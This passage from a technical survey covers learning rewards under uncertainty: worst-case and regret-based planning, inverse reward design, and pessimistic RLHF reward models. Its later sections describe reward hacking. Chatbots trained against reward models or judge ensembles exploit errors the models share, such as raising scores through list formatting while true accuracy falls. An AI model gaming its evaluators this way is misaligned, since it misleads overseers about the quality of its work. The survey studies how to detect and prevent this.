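A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, but the game value then falls to zero. In the example, the lottery's gain of 0.64 on $x_1$ becomes a loss of 0.64 if the adversary puts all the weight on $-x_1$, so the program can avoid a loss only by imitation, reproducing R's totals exactly.

### Using the demonstration as evidence

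In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) use the demonstration to narrow the set of rewards. They start with all weights between −1 and 1 and keep those under which the demonstrator's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives Ng and Russell's set, and a larger $\varepsilon$ allows for a less skilled demonstrator. They then apply maximin to the return, without subtracting a baseline.

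They illustrate the difference from Syed and Schapire's approach with two routes across a grid and two candidate rewards. The demonstrator takes the top route, which is worth 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. If $\varepsilon$ is 25, both rewards fit the demonstration. A program that must never do worse than the demonstrator has to take the top route, since the bottom one is worse under the first reward. Maximin takes the bottom route because it guarantees 90, while the top route guarantees only 70.

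This result doesn't need a tolerance as large as 25. Mixtures of the two rewards are also in the set, and for any small tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, one of them makes the top route worth $90 - \varepsilon$. Maximin therefore takes the bottom route if the designer allows for any doubt about the demonstrator's skill, and loses 10 if the first reward is the true one. By definition, the demonstrator's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every reward in the set, so copying the demonstrator keeps regret within $\varepsilon$ as long as the environment stays the same. Minimax regret improves on copying mainly when the environment changes.

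Huang and colleagues' method allows for such changes because weights learned in one environment apply in any other with the same features. It can also combine demonstrators from different environments, each of whom adds constraints on the same weights.

The set has too many inequalities to list, but testing one candidate $w$ is simple. The program finds the best policy for $w$ and compares its reward under $w$ with that of the demonstrator's policy. If the best policy earns over $\varepsilon$ more, the program discards $w$ and every other candidate that violates the same inequality. The ellipsoid method, which Amin and colleagues used to limit mistakes, needs only tests of this kind. Huang and colleagues proved that this method finds the exact maximin policy in polynomial time, provided that planning for a single reward also takes polynomial time.

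The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, so their experiments used a faster one. In each round the program plans for the sum of all the rewards that the adversary has picked so far, plus random noise. The adversary then picks the reward that is worst for the sum of the program's past policies, again with noise. The output is a lottery over all the policies. With probability at least $1 - 2\xi$, its lowest value after $T$ rounds is within

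$$\frac{k^2\left(6 + 4\sqrt{\ln (1/\xi)}\right)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the maximin value. This bound can be very loose. In one test with 25 features, the lottery appeared to converge after 325 rounds, when the formula still allows an error of about 450 at 90 per cent confidence. If each square has one terrain type with a weight of at most 1, and the discount factor is 0.95, no return can exceed 20. The evidence that the fast method works at that length is therefore experimental.

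In the main test, a demonstrator crossed a 10 by 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the cautious program then had to cross a 50 by 50 grid that included a fifth. Across 100 runs, the cautious program never stepped on the fifth type and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the demonstrator. A comparison program that gave the fifth type a random weight often walked across it. When moves went in a random direction a tenth of the time, the cautious program kept further away from the fifth type but sometimes still ended up on it.

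A second test used CartPole, a standard control problem in which a cart balances a pole, with two marked zones added. Each step in the left zone lost 2 points, and each step in the right zone earned 2. One demonstrator had experienced only the left zone and stayed out of it. With this demonstrator alone, the program avoided both zones and so missed the reward on the right. When it also had a demonstrator who had experienced the right zone, it moved further right. The second demonstration removed reward functions from the set, so the program lost less by being cautious, although its decision rule did not change.

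### Choosing questions by regret

Regan and Boutilier get this kind of extra information by asking for it. They apply minimax regret to a set of reward functions, usually defined by an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. The adversary's problem is harder than under maximin because regret also depends on the best policy for the reward the adversary chooses.

Their algorithm keeps a list of the adversary's replies, each of which pairs a reward with a rival policy. A linear programme finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the list. A second calculation searches the whole set of rewards for the reply that would cause this policy the most regret. If that regret is no larger than the policy's maximum regret against the list, the policy is the minimax regret choice. Otherwise the algorithm adds the new reply to the list and repeats. The second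 calculation is slow because it needs a binary variable for every action in every state. Letting these variables take any value between 0 and 1 made it much faster, with an average error well under 10 per cent on small random problems.

Each question is whether an action's reward lies above the midpoint of its current bounds, so either answer halves the interval. Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing which action to ask about. The simpler way is to choose the action with the widest interval. The other is to multiply each interval's width by how often the current policy, or the adversary's rival policy, takes that action, and choose the action with the largest product. If neither policy ever takes an action, its reward has no effect on the regret between them.

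They tested both on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With questions weighted by use, the policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions on average, and maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100, which proved the policy optimal. Most of the uncertainty about the reward remained at that point, with the combined width of the intervals still at 67.8 per cent of its original value. Asking about the widest interval reduced the width to 15.6 per cent but lowered regret more slowly.

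The two-feature example shows how this can happen. P and Q are equally good at $w = 3/7$, so choosing between them requires knowing only which side of 3/7 the weight is on. If the weight is above 3/7, P has no regret, even though 64 per cent of the original interval is still possible.

Regan and Boutilier also simulated a computing centre that had to share resources between two servers as demand changed. The model had 90 states and 10 actions, which made 900 state-action pairs. When questions were guided by regret, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12 per cent of the pairs. When the maximin policy guided the questions, they covered 68 per cent and regret fell more slowly. In the random problems, questions guided by regret soon gave a higher guaranteed value than questions guided by maximin, even though the maximin policy is chosen to maximise that value.

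Zero regret is the strongest result a conservative method can reach, because it means the policy is optimal under every reward left in the set. But the simulated users in these tests always answered truthfully. One false answer puts a bound on the wrong side of the true reward, and the program could then prove that the wrong policy is optimal.

### Adding probabilities

*Inverse Reward Design* and Brown, Niekum and Petrik's later method start from a probability distribution over rewards and then plan cautiously with it. Unlike a box of bounds or a list of inequalities, a distribution shows which rewards in the set are more likely.

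In *Inverse Reward Design*, the evidence is a reward that a designer wrote by hand. The robot assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the settings they had in mind. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average feature totals that the written reward $\tilde{w}$ produces in those training settings. If the true weights are $w$, the probability of the designer writing $\tilde{w}$ is

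$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}.$$

This is logit choice with written rewards as the options. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior for the true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

The term $Z(w)$ sums the numerator over every reward that the designer could have written. Each reward in the sum requires solving the training problem again, so the researchers used two approximations. One sums over only a random sample of these rewards. The other treats the written reward as $\beta$ demonstrations with feature totals $\tilde{\phi}$ and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

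No training route crosses lava under any reward the designer could have written, so the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior.

The robot then draws a sample of weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them, so a larger sample makes it more cautious. If the prior for lava's weight is uniform between −1 and 1, the worst of ten draws averages −0.82 and the worst of a hundred averages −0.98.

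The researchers also compared two ways of applying the worst case, and choosing the worst weights separately at each step worked better than choosing them once for the whole route. With one choice per route, a single sampled reward has to penalize every dangerous terrain at once, and a small sample may contain no such reward. But choosing at each step can be more pessimistic than maximin. Suppose one reward gives two terrains 1 and −1, and another gives them −1 and 1. A route that crosses one square of each is worth 0 under both rewards, but a robot that chooses the worst reward at each step values it at −2. Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of planning may be too pessimistic, and apply one reward to the whole problem.

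About 5 per cent of each test map was lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally often drove through it, but the cautious robot mostly avoided it. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings on every training square, but on lava one gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass. The written reward relied on one sensor, and a reward that relied on the other would have explained the training behaviour equally well. The cautious robot went to a target that registered as a target on both sensors.

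In the hardest test, the robot received 50 raw measurements instead of terrain labels and had no feature for lava. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a linear function of those measurements. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace the single worst reward with an average over the worst few per cent. This average is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Their program maximises

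$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[V_r(\pi)] + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha[V_r(\pi)],$$

where $\alpha = 0.95$ means that CVaR covers the worst 5 per cent of the posterior. With $\lambda = 1$ the program averages over the whole posterior, and with $\lambda = 0$ it considers only the tail.

Suppose every $w$ in the interval from 1/3 to 0.6 is equally likely and $\alpha$ is 0.9. P averages 5.6 overall and 4.16 over its worst tenth, while R is always worth 4.5. A program that has to choose one option outright takes P if $\lambda$ is above about 0.24 and R if it is below. Unlike maximin, this rule gives little weight to a disastrous reward that is extremely unlikely.

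The problem is a single linear programme, so solving it doesn't require alternating between players. Its main unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted.

Brown and colleagues first tested the method on a factory that can replace machine parts at a fairly predictable cost or leave them to age, which is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. They drew 2,000 rewards from the prior and set $\alpha$ to 0.99. With $\lambda = 1$, the method never replaced anything. With $\lambda = 0$, it always replaced the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes those of middle-aged ones. Intermediate values lowered the average return slightly but greatly improved returns in the tail.

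In a second test, a demonstrator walked through white squares and avoided red ones, but never visited a corner where a red square offered a short cut. When the program measured its return against the demonstrator's, it avoided red at $\lambda = 0$, the most cautious setting, and took the short cut once $\lambda$ was high enough. When it used its own return without that comparison, it took the short cut even at $\lambda = 0$, because white squares might also carry a penalty and the longer route crosses more of them.

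Brown and colleagues' method had better average and tail returns in this test than both a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's approach and a standard method that ignores risk. But they measured those returns over the same posterior that their program had optimised against, so the comparison shows that the optimisation works, but not whether the posterior describes what people want. The method also doesn't give a bound for each individual reward, and Brown and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee safety.

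### Measuring how much the feedback leaves open

Skalse and colleagues' test for ambiguity gives a yes or no answer, since ambiguity is either harmless for a given use or not. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much harm it could do. Each piece of feedback, whether a demonstration or a comparison, restricts the true reward to some set, and the rewards in all of these sets form the identified set $\mathcal{R}$. A task consists of a set of possible answers $\mathcal{X}$ and a loss $L(r, x)$, the cost of giving answer $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. The program gives the answer with the smallest worst-case loss, and that loss is

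$$I = \min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x).$$

Lazzati and Metelli call $I$ the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If the answers are policies and the loss is regret, $I$ is the minimax regret. In the two-feature example, the uninformativeness of the two observed choices is 2 for choosing outright among P, Q and R, and 0 for repeating either of the original choices. A designer who can tolerate a loss of 1 would therefore need more feedback before letting the program choose among the new options.

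The road example applies the idea to a task whose answer is a number. A road has three lanes, and each position holds a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing. Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The program isn't given these values and has to estimate how much more she likes a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left, over five steps. The true difference is 0.39. The program receives one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between trajectories, all consistent with Alice's reward.

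The difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02 across the rewards that fit this feedback. The best single estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be off by more than 0.82, half the width of the range. A program that picked an arbitrary reward from the set could at worst be off by about 1.64, if its pick was at one end of the range and the truth was at the other. A lucky pick could be closer to 0.39 than the midpoint is.

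The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback don't establish which policy Alice prefers. Steering right could leave her at most 0.62 worse off, and steering left at most 1.02. If the program had to choose one outright using minimax regret, it would steer right, which happens to be correct.

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (September 2025), Lazzati and Metelli propose planning for the centroid, or average, of a set of rewards instead of the worst case. This gives a usable answer when worst-case regret doesn't distinguish between policies. But an unbounded set has no average, so the designer must first choose a bounded part of it. As with other averaging rules, the result can depend on how the rewards are scaled, and there is no longer a bound on the loss under each reward.

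### Estimating the set from samples

These guarantees apply to the exact set, but a program usually has only a sample of behaviour. How much data it needs depends on what it has to estimate.

Syed and Schapire's program needs only the demonstrator's $k$ feature totals. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, features lie between −1 and 1, and other errors are negligible. To come within 1 of the guaranteed return with 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 11,000 demonstrations with ten features and about 19,000 with a thousand. The number of demonstrations required grows with the logarithm of the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

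Estimating the set itself takes more. For the task of comparing two policies, Lazzati and Metelli proved that their algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest worst-case loss, and estimates that loss to within $\varepsilon$, if the number of trajectories from each observed policy is about

$$\frac{S A H^5}{\varepsilon^2 \xi^2} \log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of steps takes 32 times as much. The program also has to explore each environment in which it saw a demonstration, to learn what the demonstrator could have done instead, and the data needed for this can grow with the square of the number of states.

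The remaining quantity, $\xi$, measures how much slack at least one reward leaves in every constraint, and the theorem requires it to be positive. For a demonstration, that is possible only if the designer allows the demonstrator to fall short of optimal by some margin, because no reward can make them better than optimal. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Ng and Russell's exact set. The restriction is practical because, when the constraints require exact optimality, a tiny error in the estimated behaviour can remove the true reward from the set. A margin protects against this but makes the set larger.

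More data reduces only $\varepsilon$. Lazzati and Metelli gave their program the exact policies and transition probabilities in the road example, so the possible error of 0.82 came entirely from the kind of feedback Alice gave. Reducing that error would take new comparisons or demonstrations.

### The size of problem these methods can handle

Computing exact minimax regret is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large problem. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, tried to speed this up by listing in advance every policy that is optimal for some reward in the set. The adversary's rival policy must be one of these, so an algorithm can ignore the rest.

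The length of the list depends much more on the number of unknown reward values than on the number of states. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no features of the state, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average length from about 3 policies to 11. With 64 states, going from one feature to four raised the number of unknown values from two to eight. The average length then rose from 2 policies to 6,116, and the time to compile the list rose from one second to 22 hours.

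A partial list of policies is often enough. In problems with 256 states and six unknown values, the first 500 policies gave the minimax regret to within 2 per cent. Compiling them took less than two hours, and each solution then took less than half a second. The program can compile the list before it asks the user any questions. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier add and remove policies while the user is answering, because each answer changes which rival policies matter.

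| Method | Test problem | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Regan and Boutilier, approximate regret | 90 states, 900 state-action pairs | Under 3 seconds per solution |
| Regan and Boutilier, complete list of rivals | 64 states, 8 unknown reward values | 22 hours |
| Huang and colleagues, fast method | 2,500 squares, 25 features | 55 minutes |
| Brown and colleagues | Thousands of states | A few hundred seconds |

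The times come from computers of 2009 to 2020 and would be shorter now. Brown and colleagues' time also leaves out drawing the posterior sample that their linear programme starts from. This step is slow because it usually requires solving the decision process again for each candidate reward.

Nearly all of these methods repeatedly plan for one reward at a time, so a faster planner lets them handle larger problems. Deep reinforcement learning can plan in environments with far too many states to list, but its plans are not exact. Huang and colleagues extended their theorem to planners whose error has a known limit, but they had no such limit for the planner they used in CartPole. That planner was Q-learning, which learns the long-run value of each action by trial and error. If the planner misses the best policy for a candidate reward, the demonstrator looks closer to optimal than they were,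 and the program keeps rewards it should have discarded. The set still contains the true reward if it did before, but if the planner also misses the best reply to the adversary, the guaranteed value can be lower than the program calculated.

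## Pessimism in reward models trained on human comparisons

Planning against a set of rewards is easiest when somebody can list the features that matter, but nobody can list everything that makes one chatbot reply better than another. Developers instead train a neural network, the reward model, to predict which of two replies a person will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score highly on it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since 2023, researchers have combined RLHF with worst-case rules, usually called "pessimism".

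### How training exploits a reward model

Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, the reply that a labeller chose, $y^w$, and the reply they rejected, $y^l$. Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameters $\theta$ that make the labellers' choices most probable. Under logit choice with $\beta = 1$, they maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^w) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

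The reward model usually starts as a copy of the chatbot with an extra layer that outputs a single number (Miao, Ding and colleagues, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, 2025).

Developers then adjust the chatbot's policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_\theta(x,y)] - \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes departures from the original chatbot, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\eta$ sets its weight.

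The reward model's score for a reply is the true reward plus an error, so training favours replies with large positive errors as well as good ones. If 100 equally good replies have independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution, the highest score will exceed the true reward by about 2.5 points on average. With 1,000 replies, the average excess is about 3.2 points.

Leo Gao and co-authors measured this effect in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human judges. As they optimised against a smaller reward model, the score it gave kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

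### A penalty where comparisons are thin

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) introduced a pessimistic method for rewards of the form $\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of $d$ known features. For a language model, these features are usually the output of the network's second-to-last layer.

The method starts from the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ and keeps every $\theta$ close enough to it:

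$$\Theta = \left\{\theta : (\theta - \hat\theta)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)(\theta - \hat\theta) \leq f^2 \right\}, \qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the confidence set misses the true weights, $B$ is an assumed limit on the length of the weight vector, $\lambda$ is a small positive number and $C$ is a constant. The number $\gamma$ shrinks as the possible gap between two rewards grows, because labellers who nearly always pick the same reply reveal little about how much better it is. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $z_i z_i^\top$, where $z_i$ is the difference in features between the two replies in comparison $i$. The confidence set is an ellipsoid that is wider in directions where the compared replies differed less.

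The program then applies maximin to this set. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the average features of the replies that policy $\pi$ gives, and let $v$ be the features of a reference reply. Apart from the limit $B$, the lowest value over the set has an exact formula:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \theta \cdot (\mu_\pi - v) = \hat\theta \cdot (\mu_\pi - v) - f \left\| (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2} (\mu_\pi - v) \right\|$$

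This is the ordinary estimate minus a penalty that grows when a policy relies on features the comparisons rarely tested. The reference reply acts as a baseline, which is needed because comparisons show only differences between replies. Without $v$, the program would penalise every reply for features that all replies share. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common features in the data.

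Suppose a chatbot can add a worked example, a joke, or both to a plain reply. Labellers make 1,000 comparisons. In 990 of them, they compare a reply with an example to a plain reply, and they choose the example 616 times. In the other 10, they compare a reply with a joke to a plain reply, and they choose the joke 7 times. The estimated weights are the log-odds of these choices, $\log(616/374) = 0.50$ for an example and $\log(7/3) = 0.85$ for a joke. The next table uses the plain reply as the reference, with $f = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0$.

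| Reply includes | Estimated reward | Penalty | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worked example | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A joke | 0.85 | 1.00 | −0.15 |
| Both | 1.35 | 1.01 | 0.34 |

A program that uses only the estimates includes both, while the pessimistic program leaves out the joke. If labellers made a hundred times as many comparisons, in the same proportions and with the same preferences, $f$ would fall to 0.01 and the penalty for including both would fall to 0.10. The pessimistic program would then include both too.

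### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the true weights are in the confidence set. The pessimistic value of a policy then can't exceed its true value. The program picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest pessimistic value, so it falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most the gap between the true and pessimistic values of $\pi^*$. This gives the bound

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \leq 2f \left\| (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2} (\mu_{\pi^*} - v) \right\|.$$

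The comparisons therefore need to cover the replies the best policy would give, but not every reply the program could give. The same argument applies to any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the program does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, when the data cover the best policy, no method can improve on the worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

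They constructed a case in which the plain estimate keeps failing. Two features have true weights of −1 and 0.1, and the options are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), of which (0, 1) is the best. All but one of the comparisons are between (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the remaining one is between (1, 0) and (0, 0). The labeller has a 27 per cent chance of picking (1, 0) in that comparison, although it is worse by 1. If that happens, the estimated weight on the first feature is positive, so a program that relies on the estimate picks (1, 1) or (1, 0) and loses at least 1. More comparisons between (1, 1) and (1, 0) don't correct this. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic program's loss shrank as the data grew, but the loss of the program using the plain estimate didn't.

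The theorem assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features, that the weights are within the limit $B$, and that labellers follow logit choice exactly. If the best replies contain something that labellers rarely compared, the bound becomes too large to be useful. For rewards that aren't linear in their parameters, as in a neural network trained end to end, Zhu and colleagues' error bound includes a term that doesn't vanish however many comparisons there are.

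They extend the method to demonstrations by treating each one as a logit choice among all possible trajectories. The bound then grows with the number of trajectories, which is usually enormous.

Calculating the set is impractical for a large network, so later work has looked for ways to avoid it. One method, VPO, discourages overoptimisation by adding a term to the training objective. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for linear rewards, again if the data have sufficient coverage. Explicit pessimism may sometimes be unnecessary. In the four-option case, the program takes the option with the highest estimate, but chatbot training also includes the KL penalty, which keeps replies close to those in the data. Zhu and colleagues regard such penalties as a form of pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is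 Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that acting on plain estimates can be efficient.

Other researchers use the set to choose which comparisons to request. The method in *OPRIDE* (2026) keeps every policy that could still be the best and requests a comparison between the two whose values are most uncertain. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses demonstrations to find a set of policies that very probably contains the best one, then requests comparisons only within that set.

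### What more comparisons cannot settle

In the joke example, the program became less cautious as it received more comparisons. That is the right response to sampling error, but more data of the same kind does not narrow an identified set.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the identified set is often a single point, because the frequencies of logit choices determine every weight if the compared replies differ in enough ways. The exception is a feature that never varies between the compared replies. For example, if none of the comparisons includes a joke, the entry for jokes in $\Sigma$ is zero. The penalty for including a joke is then at least $f/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which never falls below $CB$, however many comparisons of worked examples are added. The linear method therefore guards against this part of the identified set, as long as jokes are among its features and $B$ is a true limit on the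 weights.

A deep network has no fixed list of features from which to build such a set. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that calculated uncertainty sets cover only the uncertainty from having a finite number of comparisons, not the uncertainty about the features the network learned in pretraining. Two networks can fit the same comparisons equally well and still give different rewards to a reply unlike any in the data.

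A penalty with a fixed weight does not relax automatically. The KL penalty is one example, and Miao and colleagues propose another. They train a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each reply into a short list of numbers and tries to discard everything that doesn't help to predict preferences. In tests on four language models and 15 datasets, replies that exploited the reward model stood out in this compressed space, far from the replies that the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. They therefore penalise a reply according to its Mahalanobis distance from those earlier replies:

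$$\sqrt{(h - m)^\top S^{-1} (h - m)}$$

Here $h$ is the compressed reply, and $m$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the earlier compressed replies. The distance gives more weight to directions in which the earlier replies varied little.

Miao and colleagues argue that this penalty is equivalent to pessimism in the compressed space if the reward is linear there. If each comparison pairs two independent replies from the earlier chatbot, and we ignore differences between prompts, $\Sigma$ is twice $S$. With $m$ as the reference and $\lambda = 0$, the two penalties for a single reply then differ only by a constant factor. But $f$ shrinks as comparisons accumulate, whereas the developer tunes the weight on the Mahalanobis distance. A fixed weight penalises unfamiliar replies whatever the source of the uncertainty, including replies that are better. If the compression discards something that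 people care about, the penalty can't reflect it.

Liu and colleagues' set of correlated rewards, described earlier, also stays wide, because its width depends on an assumed correlation, not on sample size.

### Choosing replies without identifying the reward

Some of this ambiguity is harmless if the chatbot itself never changes. In *best-of-n* selection, a program draws several replies from the chatbot and returns the one it judges best. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when a program can learn to do this from data alone. In its setting, each reply is either acceptable or not. The program sees prompts with $k$ correctly labelled replies each, and must then pick an acceptable reply to a new prompt from $k$ new replies.

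The chatbot must give an acceptable reply with at least some probability $p$ for almost every prompt. Then $\frac{1}{p}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ replies are enough to include an acceptable one with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. If $p = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that means 24 replies.

Whether the program can learn to recognise an acceptable reply depends on the class of rules that might define acceptability. Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension of a class as the largest number of pairs of replies for which every pattern of verdicts is possible, where a verdict accepts one reply in a pair and rejects the other. If every rule in the class accepts replies up to some maximum length, the dimension is 0, because no rule accepts a longer reply and rejects a shorter one, and the program can choose the shortest reply. If a rule may set either a maximum or a minimum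 length, the dimension is 1. If the class contains every possible rule, the dimension is infinite, and the program can't infer anything about new replies from verdicts on old ones. Hanneke and colleagues proved that the program can learn the task if and only if the dimension is finite.

This result doesn't require a unique reward. The new replies come from the same chatbot as the labelled ones, so with unlimited data any two rules that fit the labels would agree on almost all the new replies. The guarantee holds without a worst-case rule, but only if the true rule is in the class and the labels are exact. It wouldn't cover a chatbot that further training had led to produce new kinds of reply.

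### Ensembles as a rough substitute for the set

A developer who can't calculate the set of rewards that fit the human comparisons can train several reward models and treat them as a sample from it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the lowest score applies maximin to each reply separately, which can be more pessimistic than using one worst-case reward for the whole policy.

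Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may shift probability towards low rewards but pays for each departure from the ensemble's own distribution. The resulting score is

$$\tilde r = -\eta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\eta}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is now the price that the adversary pays. At a very high price this is the mean, and at a very low price it is the lowest score. If the rewards have a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\eta$.

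Suppose eight of ten models give a reply a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4. With $\eta = 1$ the formula gives 0.43, and with $\eta = 0.2$ it gives −0.68. For the same values of $\eta$, the variance rule gives 0.68 and −2.2. The −2.2 is below every model's score because ten scores split between two values don't resemble a normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues stress that any such rule is only as informative as the distribution it uses.

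Early tests looked promising. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its preferences. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 replies, all three rules improved the final score by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, the gain was up to about 75 per cent. The two conservative rules showed no overoptimisation in these tests, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made it perform notably worse.

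Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. Logit comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt, and if each model in an ensemble has its own constant, the lowest score is meaningless. They therefore trained the models to keep the sum of the two rewards in each pair close to zero. They then compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in the final training on preferences. In a summarisation task, summaries selected by a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.3 per cent for ensembles whose members differed only in final training and 90 per cent for those whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the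 ensembles' errors.

Taking the lowest score in the ensemble generally did worse than the other rules for combining scores, and taking the mean was usually the best or close to it. Making the ensemble members more diverse helped more than combining their scores more cautiously.

### Errors that all the members share

No way of combining an ensemble's scores helps when every member makes the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes. In their data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of both the chosen and the rejected replies were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50 per cent of replies were. Summaries doubled in length in one task, but became shorter and left out numbers in another that rewarded factual accuracy. The ensemble members were similarly accurate on familiar replies but extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

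*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem with a more varied ensemble. The researchers trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four language models from different developers as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training the share of correct answers fell while the average verdict kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement gives no warning of this. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u$. With $J$ judges,

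$$\text{variance of the average error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement means the variance of the judges' scores for one reply. The shared error stays in the average and never appears in the disagreement. The next table sets both variances to 0.5. Its last column gives the amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality when a program picks from 100 equally good replies, with normal errors that are independent between replies.

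| Judges | Variance of the average error | Disagreement | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1.8 |

Adding ninety-five more judges hardly helps. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal the shared error at all. If $h$ is any function of the reply that averages zero, adding it to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, if every judge overrates list-format replies, the scores are exactly what they would be if those replies were good. This is an identification problem, and an ensemble responds only to the small part of it on which its members differ.

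Solving the problem of shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble. One stronger judge isn't enough, because random errors in its scores can't be distinguished from an error the whole ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality can separate the shared error from the noise, provided the measures' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. Exact checkers exist for much of mathematics and programming but not for most questions of taste or tact.

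### Uncertainty about one person and disagreement among many

The methods above treat the labellers as if they shared one reward. Real labellers can want different things, and some researchers apply maximin to the groups they belong to. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and co-authors introduced in 2024, fits a separate reward model to each group and trains the policy to maximise

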